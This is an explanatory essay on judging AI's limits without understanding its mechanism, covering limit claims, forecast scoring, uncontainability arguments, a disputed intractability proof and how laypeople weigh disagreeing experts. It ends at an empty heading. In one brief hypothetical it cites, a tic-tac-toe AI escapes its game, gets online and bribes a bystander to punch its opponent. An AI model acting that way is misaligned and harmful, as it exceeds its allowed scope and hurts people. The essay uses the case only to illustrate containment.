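# Judging the limits of a technology one does not understand, and the use of analogies in forecasting AI

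## What it means to judge the limits of a technology

Judging the limits of a technology means deciding what it will not be able to do. Most people who have to decide this cannot explain how the technology works. Examples are a hospital manager who buys diagnostic software and a legislator who votes on a rule for driverless cars. A limit claim is a statement that a technology cannot do something, either ever or by a given date. A layperson is someone without training in the technology, even if they are an expert in another field. A heart surgeon, for example, is a layperson about jet engines.

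In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, listed tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) could not perform, including solving math and science problems that require novel insight. Three months later OpenAI (2026), the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. He conjectured that among n points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly distance 1 apart grows no faster than n^(1+o(1)), barely faster than n itself. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number (a refinement by Will Sawin of Princeton puts it at 0.014). Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and the number theorist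 Arul Shankar credited current models with "original ingenious ideas".

Whether anyone was entitled to make the February claim depends on what the claim rested on. A claim that a machine cannot do something may rest on a law of physics, a mathematical proof, a missing mechanism, the cost, or the fact that the machine has failed so far. These grounds differ in strength and in how far a person can check them without mechanism knowledge, which is knowledge of how a technology produces its results rather than of what it has done so far.

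### Five grounds for a limit claim

Nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, one that does work indefinitely with no outside source of energy, because it would break the laws of thermodynamics. Those laws hold for machines of every size and design, so a person can apply them to a machine without seeing inside it. In 1979 the inventor Joseph Newman tried to patent a motor that he claimed put out more power than it drew. The US Patent Office refused, Newman appealed, and a court asked the National Bureau of Standards to test the device. In 1986 the Bureau concluded that the output did not exceed the input, a result that did not depend on what anyone thought of Newman's theory of his motor.

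A layperson can go wrong by applying a sound law to the wrong thing. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) gives the example of early computers, which ran on vacuum tubes. Physics rules out packing a million tubes into a square inch, but engineers then invented the transistor, which showed that this limit applied to tubes and had little bearing on computing. He argues that nobody can point to a physical law that would prevent further progress in language models, the programs behind chatbots, only to a series of lines that people expect them not to cross.

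Mathematical proof can be just as final, and some proofs exist for language models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) has a theorem that every such model will "hallucinate", or give false answers, on some inputs. The proof uses diagonalization, an old argument in logic. One lists every possible model as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and every possible question as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. One then defines the true answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s answer, the true answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s, and so on down both lists. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The theorem holds for any design and any training method, so one can apply it without knowing how a model works. It does require the premise, stated in the paper, that a true answer exists and can be defined outside the whole set of models. The theorem also does not establish how often a model errs, or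 whether it errs on anything a person would ask.

Other proofs depend on assumptions about how the machine works. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats an answer as the outcome of an auction among parts of the model, each of which holds some of the knowledge. He proves that when a question makes the parts contest a fact they hold in common, no way of combining their reports can simultaneously convey that knowledge truthfully, avoid unearned confidence, keep the relevant parts engaged and give the best answer. He argues that the same conflict arises inside the transformer, the design behind most current models. A layperson cannot judge whether the auction accurately describes a working model, because that depends on the model's mechanism. But a layperson can compare any theorem with the claim someone bases on it. For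 example, a proof that a model errs on some input does not show that it cannot do your taxes.

An argument from a missing mechanism holds that a machine cannot do a task because it lacks a part the task needs. Someone who doesn't understand the mechanism can't check whether the task needs that part or whether the machine lacks it, and even someone who does understand it can be wrong. Around 2021, Carlini was fairly certain that training a model to predict the next fragment of text would never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs, and he now says he was wrong. He also rebuts the argument that a language model cannot solve problems that take many steps because it performs a finite amount of computation for each fragment it produces. The computation per fragment is finite, but a model can write out an intermediate step, read it back and continue from there. Developers have since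 trained models to do this for hundreds or thousands of fragments before they answer.

A technology can be possible but too expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of training a leading model at about $500 million, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation, and warns that companies may cut back if the revenue does not come. Such cuts would limit AI regardless of what the models could have learned. Laypeople can judge this kind of limit fairly well, since anyone can compare a price with a budget, but it is harder to guess what somebody will be willing to pay. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* at roughly $2,000. In September 2026 it spent at least a thousand times as much on one problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed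 by credit controversy* (2026), "millions of dollars" and roughly 10,000 AI agents went into a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI began the effort after its researchers heard rumors that two comparably famous problems had been solved. An outsider who estimated the budget from the theorem's market value would not have predicted that OpenAI would spend so much.

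The remaining ground is present failure, which anyone can inspect. People post examples of a chatbot miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", and anyone who doubts them can type in the question. But it is hard to infer from a failure that a model cannot do the task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a single failure may come from ambiguous wording, a random slip or a scoring program that misreads the answer. Even when the failure is real, the model may still have the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates absent abilities, which only more training could supply, from latent ones, which a better prompt can bring out. Adding large numbers was a latent ability. Models did poorly at it until people told them to work step by step, and then their scores jumped.

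In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that, roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". A failure therefore counts against the ability only if the test got the model to try and tested X itself. In their example, a man named Kevin may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If the examiners show him only Yuan dynasty vases, his results bear on the Ming question only as far as the two kinds of vase are alike. Professional testers' results also depend heavily on the examples and prompts they choose, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concedes, it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something. The report's own claim about novel insight was of this kind, since it summarized what current systems could not yet do.

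### Now, by a date, and never

"Cannot" can mean three things, each of which needs different support. "It cannot do this now" describes existing machines, and repeated, well-made tests can support it. "It cannot do this by 2030" is a forecast that depends on how fast the technology is changing and how much money will go into it, so cost is often the natural basis for the claim. "It can never do this" needs a law of physics or a proof. A missing mechanism supports a claim somewhere between a forecast and a "never". It may rule out a given design for good, but the limit no longer holds once someone adds the missing part or works around its absence.

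The February claim was about the present and drew on evidence published before December 2025. Read strictly, it may well have been true, since the model that refuted Erdős was new. But a reader who took it as a guide to the rest of 2026 was wrong by May 20. Carlini makes the same distinction, between "can not" and "currently do not", and complains that his fellow researchers have often confused the two.

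The wording was also a problem, because "novel insight" is hard to define. As Carlini observes, a new idea is usually an old idea applied to a different problem. The Erdős disproof fits that description. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew its tools, and the surprise was that those tools applied to points in a plane. Someone determined to rescue the claim could therefore argue that the model had no novel insight. Carlini suggests writing down in advance one specific feat that would change your mind. This doesn't require knowing how the technology works, and if someone who claims a limit can't name such a feat, the claim is probably too vague to judge.

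### Trained systems and designed systems

With most machines, somebody knows how the machine works even if the user does not. A person who wonders whether an elevator can carry a piano can ask the engineer, who works it out from the drawings. Ordinary software is similar. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that when a food delivery app lets you tip the driver, it is because a human programmed that in.

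Developers make a language model in another way. They set up a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. They feed it text and have it predict what comes next. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little to improve the network's predictions. After billions or trillions of examples, the developers refine the result with further training, for instance by rewarding good answers. No one writes the part that does arithmetic or the part that rhymes. As OpenAI wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

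Researchers can sometimes recover a mechanism afterwards. For that same study, OpenAI's researchers trained small models with most of the weights fixed at zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace. They then worked out how one model picks the correct quotation mark, single or double, to close quoted text in computer code. A few units detect the opening mark and its type, and another step copies that type to the end. The circuit still worked when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed when the circuit's few connections were deleted. This is full mechanism knowledge, but only of one small skill in a model far smaller than the leading ones.

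For nearly everything else, the makers find out what a model can do by trying it. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of the safety organization Redwood Research says of such systems, "You're sort of growing it." The Erdős result came about this way. OpenAI ran the model on a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether such systems could contribute to research, and one of the attempts produced a proof. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at that problem.

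This reduces the expert's advantage over the layperson but does not eliminate it. Developers know how much data and computing went into a model, have access to models the public has not seen, and are better at drawing out latent abilities. But to learn what a model cannot do, they have no blueprint to consult and must rely mostly on test results, a kind of evidence that laypeople can also read.

### Historical and hypothetical analogies

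When nobody can work out a technology's limits from its design, people turn to comparisons. An analogy has a source, the familiar case people reason from, and a target, the unfamiliar case they reason about. Carlini gives an example of each of the two main kinds of analogy, both with language models as the target.

Carlini draws a historical analogy between AI and the American space program. NASA began in 1958 with 0.1% of the federal budget. Its funding rose tenfold in three years and fourfold again in the next four, and by 1969 it had landed people on the Moon. An observer in the 1960s might reasonably have expected bases there and astronauts on Mars. Instead, NASA's share of federal spending halved within about five years of its peak, and the landings ended in 1972. Progress in AI has also depended on fast-growing spending, so it might also stall when that spending stops growing.

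A hypothetical analogy compares a technology to an invented case. In one example, people try to reach the Moon by building taller and taller towers, which get them closer but can never get them there. Today's language models may be like those towers, and human-level AI may need the equivalent of a rocket. Carlini once believed something like this, but he now objects that physics explains why towers fail, while nobody has a comparable explanation for language models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks's story of Isaac Newton being shown an iPhone is also a hypothetical analogy. Readers can look up what happened to NASA's budget, but they can't check the outcome of a hypothetical case in the same way because its inventor chose it.

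### How to score a forecast

Limit claims with a date are the easiest of the three kinds to grade as forecasts. A claim that a technology will never do something can be proved false, but it has no deadline after which it can be marked true. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gave a 10% probability that AI would disprove a prominent mathematical conjecture by the end of the year. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The event happened, so the forecaster scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, while a rival who had said 70% scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. If the year had passed without such a disproof, the first forecaster would have scored 0.01 and the rival 0.49. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

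One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Evaluators therefore average the score over many questions, and can use the averages to compare experts with the public on AI forecasts whose dates have passed. Exaggerating one's confidence worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, whereas claiming certainty raises the expected score to 0.30. Brier's original formula gives values twice as large, from 0 to 2, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same version.

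The score is least informative about very unlikely events. This is a problem for claims about a technology's limits, because "it cannot do this by 2030" amounts to a probability close to zero. If the feat does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 5% scores 0.0025. The scores differ by only 0.0024 even though the second forecaster thought the feat five times as likely, so it takes a great many such questions to find out which forecaster was right.

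## The argument that people cannot see the limits of what they do not understand

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, doubts that people can judge a forecast about sufficiently distant technology before its date has passed. His 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review gives seven reasons why people mispredict AI. One is that when a machine performs a single task, people assume it has the general competence of a person who can do that task. Another starts from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's third law: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic."

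### Newton and the iPhone

Brooks imagines a time machine that brings Isaac Newton from the late 17th century to the present-day chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, which he would recognize. Someone hands him an iPhone. It plays a film of the English countryside and church music he would have heard, then displays his own annotated copy of the *Principia*, which he can enlarge by pinching. Newton had split white light into colors and explained gravity, but he never separated chemistry from alchemy, and Brooks thinks he could not explain even roughly how the phone works.

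The phone then serves as a lamp, a camera, a mirror and a calculator. It counts Newton's steps and lets him talk to people anywhere in the world. What else might he think it could do? Prisms work forever, so he might expect the same of the phone, since he knows nothing of electricity and would not guess that it needs charging. It gives light without fire, so perhaps it can also turn lead into gold. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

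1. Newton cannot explain how the phone works.
2. Someone who cannot explain how a thing works cannot tell what it is unable to do.
3. A technology far enough in the future is to us as the phone is to Newton.
4. So we do not know the limits of such a technology, and nobody can refute what anyone says about it.

Brooks criticizes claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world. People kept telling him that he did not understand how powerful AGI would be. He answers that this is not an argument. Nobody knows how to build AGI or whether it can exist, he says, and people in a debate can easily treat something with unknown properties as "powerful without limit".

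Newton could have found some of the phone's limits without being able to explain it, because in the story he is holding one that works. If he left the screen on overnight, it would go dark, and he would know that the phone does not run forever. He might even have guessed this beforehand, since a prism only redirects light from elsewhere, while the phone shines in a dark chapel, and the things in Newton's world that did that, candles and oil lamps, burned out. He could also put the phone next to a piece of lead and wait to see whether the lead changed. If it didn't, that would be some evidence that the phone could not change lead, though not proof, since he might have missed a button.

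People today are a further counterexample. Few iPhone owners could explain a transistor, yet none of them expects the phone to turn lead into gold. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, gives the reason. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry so precisely, and know so well how those rules arise from the behavior of molecules, that even an arbitrarily clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals (nuclear reactions can do it). Newton did not know those rules, and he would have been just as wrong about gold if he had never seen an iPhone. He missed this limit because he did not know a general law, which a person can learn without understanding how the phone works.

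Extending the argument from Newton's phone to future technology raises a different problem. Newton could have learned something about the phone's limits by leaving it on overnight, but nobody in 2017 could test an AGI, because none existed. Brooks is right that this makes vague claims hard to refute. But a claim with a date and a test, such as "an AI will disprove a prominent mathematical conjecture by the end of 2026", can be refuted even if nobody can explain how the machine would do it.

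If nobody can refute claims about what AGI would do, as Brooks concludes, then nobody can refute pessimists' claims about what it would fail to do either. He adds that nothing in the universe is without limit. That is surely true, but it doesn't help much, because the limit may lie far beyond anything we care about. He also has more direct evidence for expecting slow progress, which the Newton story does not strengthen. For example, AI has struggled with common sense for 50 years, and factories keep old equipment for decades.

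### The air conditioner

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a case that supports the opposite conclusion. In the version given in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he wrote for, people in the 11th century want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over some surfaces. But they would not recognize an air conditioner as a good solution if somebody showed them a sketch of one without running it or explaining how it works. An air conditioner compresses a vapor, which makes it hot, lets it shed that heat outdoors, and then lets it expand, which leaves it colder than the room. Someone who did not know that pressure affects temperature would see a pump pushing something around a loop of pipe, and no reason for the room to get cooler.

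The LessWrong entry moves the story to the 10th century and makes a stronger claim. Even people who hit on the exact blueprint would not expect it to cool anything until someone told them how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity drives a compressor. The entry uses this example to define "strong uncontainability". An agent is strongly uncontainable, relative to you, if it can succeed by a strategy that you would not expect to work even after hearing it described exactly.

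Newton sees what the phone does but doesn't have its design, while the medieval reader has the whole design but never sees the machine run. AI developers are in some ways closer to the reader, since they have every weight of their model, but they can also run it.

There are reasons to expect people to miss a lot in this way. People in the 20th century could do things that people in the 10th could not have recognized in advance, despite having the same human brains, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation to have the final laws of nature. Some subjects, such as human psychology, are also complicated and have produced surprises before. But well-understood subjects like chemistry leave less room for surprise. An argument on LessWrong also draws on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations. This would be even harder to explain if faster-than-light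 travel were possible, which is weak evidence that no agent, however advanced, can manage it.

A small enough game has no hidden options, so even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Arbital adds the condition that the machine cannot act outside the game. Otherwise it might use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

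People can miss both the limits and the abilities of what they don't understand. Newton took alchemy seriously, but later chemistry ruled out what the alchemists hoped for. He also had no notion of a voice carrying to another continent, which later physics made possible. Brooks has to show him the phone calls and the step counter because Newton would never have thought to ask about them. Someone who remembers only the gold will conclude that people expect too much of what they don't understand, but the air conditioner suggests that they expect too little. The inventors of these stories chose their cases knowing how the technology turned out, so we can't use the stories to judge which mistake is more common.

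### Wider forecasts

If ignorance can hide errors in both directions, it is a reason to make a forecast wider, without making it more or less optimistic. Suppose a forecaster's middle estimate for when AI will be able to do some job is 2035, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. She then gives about a 2% chance that it happens by 2030 and about a 2% chance that it still hasn't happened by 2040. Now she realizes that she understands the technology less well than she thought, and she doubles the standard deviation to 5 years. Both chances rise to about 16%. Her confidence in "it cannot do this by 2030" falls from 98% to 84%, and so does her confidence in "it will do this by 2040". The middle estimate is still 2035, and it has to come from some other evidence. (Real forecasts of this kind are lopsided, since the feat cannot arrive in the past and may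 never arrive at all.)

Yudkowsky made a point of this kind in 2024 about an analysis by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who argued that AI able to do any remote worker's job might be only a few years away. Portside's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a repost of a Vox article, describes Aschenbrenner's graph. One axis matched AI models to people, with GPT-2 as a preschooler, and put an automated AI researcher six orders of magnitude above GPT-4. The article objects that this axis is invented and questions why the gap should be six orders of magnitude rather than five or ten. Yudkowsky replied that AGI by 2027 was plausible "because we are too ignorant to rule it out". Such ignorance is a good reason not to put the chance at 2%, but it does not justify putting it at 80%. The article concludes that people who do not know which problems larger models will solve cannot confidently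 announce either limits or abilities.

In March 2025, Carlini applied the idea to his own forecast. He wrote that he would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if in five years they had only become cheaper and better in ordinary ways. He expected something in between. He still believed that some fundamental obstacle would keep the models from growing exponentially more capable, but admitted he had "no earthly idea" what it was.

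He was also unsure who bears the burden of proof. Someone who claims that a box can do anything a human can do ought to prove it. But once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude and someone says it will hold for three more, perhaps the doubter has to explain why it will stop.

Widening a forecast makes it less useful. Someone who answers 50% to every question, for example, gives no information. To do better without knowing how the technology works, a forecaster needs facts that hold regardless of the mechanism.

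### A bound from physics

Conservation of energy is one such fact. A 13 watt-hour phone battery holds 13 × 3,600 = 46,800 joules. Lifting a 70 kg person takes 70 × 9.81 ≈ 687 joules per meter, so the phone could lift the person at most 46,800 ÷ 687 ≈ 68 meters. The same reasoning answers Newton's question about whether the phone would work forever, since a phone that draws 1 watt would drain the battery in 13 hours.

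Newton could not have done this calculation, because physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 19th century and he had no way of finding out that the battery held 13 watt-hours. A person can use the method without knowing how the device works, but needs a general law and a measurement of what goes into the device.

The result is also only an upper limit, and a real iPhone cannot lift anyone. The limit covers only work done with the phone's own energy. If its owner uses it to call a crane operator, the relevant limit is the crane's. This matters for AI because an AI system's output is mostly text that people and other machines act on, using energy from elsewhere.

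The physical bounds on mental work are too loose to be of much use. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The phone's battery could therefore power some 1.6 × 10²⁵ erasures. Nobody knows how many erasures it takes to prove a theorem or write a good novel, so the bound rules out neither. Human brains do both, and Yudkowsky estimates that each operation at a synapse uses more than a million times the minimum energy.

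### Predicting the result without the moves

In 1997 the IBM chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Arbital observes that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict each of Deep Blue's moves, but can still predict that Deep Blue will win.

Chess players put numbers on this with the Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player with rating R₁ who meets one with rating R₂ has an expected score of

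E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

If an engine's rating is 800 points above its opponent's, its expected score is E = 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)) = 1/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99 points per game. With a lead of 400 points, it is about 0.91. Someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can do this calculation, because it requires only the two ratings and the assumption that both sides are trying to win.

The ratings, however, come from earlier games. A new machine has no rating until it has played, so the method cannot predict what an untested technology will do. A chess rating also does not apply to other tasks, or even to chess under other conditions, such as when an engine starts without its queen. The formula is hard to check when the gap in ratings is very large, because it takes hundreds of games to distinguish an expected score of 0.99 from one of 0.999. In tic-tac-toe, extra intelligence soon stops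 helping, because two competent players always draw.

An engine's rating also sets no upper limit on strength, because it compares the engine only with opponents it has met, and next year's engine may beat them all. An observer cannot infer strength from strange moves either. According to Arbital, a program may be unpredictable because it searches among options that people handle badly, even though it is worse than they are overall.

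### A theorem against human-like AI

Unlike ratings, a mathematical proof could in principle set a limit for machines that nobody has built yet. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable. A problem is intractable if no method can solve it in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, so large cases take astronomically long. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is not inevitable, and that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that only seem to resemble a human mind.

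Their argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, present or future. She must find a program, no larger than some size K, that chooses human-like behavior slightly more often than chance would. If B is the set of all possible behaviors and Bₛ the set of those a person might show in situation s, her program A must satisfy

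Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 5 of 100 possible behaviors are human-like, for example, she has to beat 5% by a little. She does not even have to succeed every time, only with a probability that is not negligible.

The proof works by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples of inputs, each with an answer of 0 or 1, and promises that either some small, fast program predicts every answer correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. The solver has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could give it the puzzle's examples and test the program it produced on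 fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts failed, probably none does. The method would then solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the flaw. D starts as the distribution of human behavior, but by the time the learning method receives the puzzle, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behavior well and still fail on the puzzle's examples, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction. If the method must instead work on every such distribution, the theorem holds, but it means only that some patterns are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

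To illustrate the error, Guerzhoy replaces "human behavior" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can learn to label ImageNet, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. A neural network had successfully labeled ImageNet by 2012. The mistake is like calling a particular logic puzzle hard because the hardest puzzles of its type are hard.

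To repair the proof, someone would need a mathematical description of human behavior, which nobody has, and would have to show that this behavior is among the patterns that are hard to learn. But human behavior has a great deal of structure. People who play chess, for example, mostly follow the rules. Learning methods can also have built-in leanings that suit a certain kind of data, as convolutional networks do with images, and the proof would have to rule out a leaning that suits human behavior.

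One possible repair to the proof relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms whose output looks random. For instance, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person had encrypted with a secret random key. Guerzhoy replies that such a failure would be interesting only if the unlearnable cases mattered in their own right. He claims that the proof leaves open whether human-level AI is possible, not that he has shown it is.

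His rebuttal has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. Van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article announced by Radboud University.

The other arguments that language models have built-in limits are further from proof. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts them by their central claim: that no computer can produce human-level language, that doing so would take too long, that a model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data, that the models cannot represent what it requires, or that language is not computation at all. The physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove, belongs to the first group. Many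 of the others are claims about learning, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument that a language model lacks an internal model of the world. A large enough network could represent such a model, but whether it can learn one from text is an open question. Guerzhoy finds that even the arguments he can state precisely are far from proof, usually because cognitive science is not advanced enough or because a result about the hardest cases is weak evidence about typical ones.

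Most laypeople could not check Hirahara's theorem or the reduction built on it, but they can ask where a proof about human-like AI uses a fact about humans. Van Rooij and colleagues write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition", and no later step of their proof adds one.

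## How a layperson can judge experts who disagree

A layperson can sometimes find a gap in a proof without following all of it, but can't check most of what experts say about AI this way. People therefore tend to judge a technology by choosing whom to believe, which is hard when well-informed people disagree. The journalist Dylan Matthews describes this problem in Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025). François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and ARC-AGI, a benchmark meant to test whether AI has reached broadly human-level intelligence, was known for challenging optimistic predictions. He now expected such AI sooner than before because researchers had made big progress on models' weakness at recalling and applying what they had learned. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast follows what leading AI scientists think, now expected it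 later than before because he saw no easy way to make models learn on the job from their own failures, as people do. Matthews knew less than either man and asked how he was supposed to figure out who was right.

### Why laypeople depend on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that trusting experts is rational. He believes that relativity physics is correct, although he cannot read the books that support it and suspects he lacks the mathematical ability ever to read them. He holds that person B has good reason to believe a claim if B has good reason to believe that person A has good reason to believe it. B's reasons are about A, for instance that A has done the necessary research, and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. B may also rely on C, who vouches for A, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

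Hardwig rejects the advice to think for yourself, because someone who did so on every subject would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". A layperson might think of a devastating objection to what an expert says, but only someone with the expert's training can tell how good the objection is. Hardwig concludes that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to those they acknowledge as experts.

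This does not help Matthews much. In a footnote, Hardwig admits that he has not solved the problem of a patient whose doctors disagree, and says only that the patient should not make his own diagnosis. He also assumes that studying a question for a long time helps a person answer it. Years of work on language models surely help a person explain how current models behave, but they may not help that person predict what models will be unable to do in 2030. Researchers have tried to find out whether expertise improves prediction by scoring experts' forecasts.

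### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks whether people who remain novices can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another when the two disagree. He suggests that they look at the arguments the experts exchange, whether other experts agree, and the experts' credentials, track records, interests and biases.

Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments because the arguments depend on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check. Matthews can confirm from experience that people learn on the job. He understands the claim that nobody has an easy way to add this skill to a model, but he can't tell whether it is true. A novice can still watch how each expert responds to the other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more. For example, a reader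 who can't follow the theorem against human-like AI can still look up whether van Rooij and colleagues have answered Guerzhoy's objection to it.

The inference is weak, though. Researchers also ignore objections they consider foolish, and Goldman himself warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

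Counting the experts on each side looks easier, but Goldman shows why the count can mislead. Suppose an expert, X, would say "no AI will learn on the job by 2030" with probability 0.8 if that were true and 0.4 if it were false. Hearing X say it multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so a novice who began at 50% should move to 67%. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again, by

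P(Y agrees | X says it, and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X says it, and it is false).

If Y is just as reliable and reached the view independently, this ratio is also 2, and the novice moves to 80%. If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the novice stays at 67%. The same holds for any number of followers, even if each follows X only 80% of the time, as long as they are no more likely to do so when X is right.

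Agreement among researchers who belong to one school, read the same papers and trust the same graph is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent researchers. The experts behind the February 2026 claim about novel insight, for example, had largely the same published tests as evidence, so if those tests were out of date, the experts would all be wrong.

David Coady disputes part of this in *When experts disagree*, arguing that experts who lack independence can still add weight and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. For instance, if a follower chose carefully whom to follow, that choice is some evidence about the leader. Levy raises the more practical difficulty that it takes knowledge of the field to tell when scientists rely on each other too much. They rightly rely on each other all the time, as when a biologist accepts the theory of evolution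 partly on trust. A novice can at least ask whether the experts who agree cite different experiments.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A credential is stronger evidence of expertise when outsiders can see that the field works. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, trusts licensed aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. AI research has also visibly succeeded at building systems, and Chollet's software and benchmark show that he understands how people build and test models. But no institution certifies anyone's ability to predict what models will never do, so credentials are a better guide to claims about present systems than to forecasts.

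An expert's interests are among the easiest things for an outsider to check. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could have an innocent explanation, such as companies choosing to study their most promising drugs, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about company-sponsored reports.

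The head of a company that sells language models gains when investors expect rapid progress. If he would predict rapid progress whether or not he believed in it, his prediction is no evidence, by the same reasoning that applies to followers. His admission that a model can't do something deserves more weight because it goes against his interests. Skeptics have interests too, if only in their reputations. Chollet's shift toward optimism went against his reputation, which suggests that something other than habit changed his mind. But Patel also changed his mind, in response to his own reporting, so Matthews can't decide which of them to believe on this basis. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot. Goldman notes that researchers may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to win funding, and a novice who asks other members of the field will not discover this.

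Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best source of evidence about whom to trust. In 2000 an ordinary person could not tell whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, would have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can infer that she has some special knowledge. Similarly, a car owner can tell that a repair worked because the car starts again.

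In AI, however, few people have made many predictions whose dates have passed. Goldman's examples are convincing partly because guessing would almost never succeed. A doctor has to pick one medicine from tens of thousands. "AI will do this by 2030" has only two possible outcomes, so someone flipping a coin would be right half the time. An expert therefore needs a long list of such predictions before the record means much, and a record of building good models is no substitute. Matthews turned to a forecasting tournament that began in 2022 and was designed to produce such records. According to the article's headline, the experts "were all wrong".

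### What fluent talk proves

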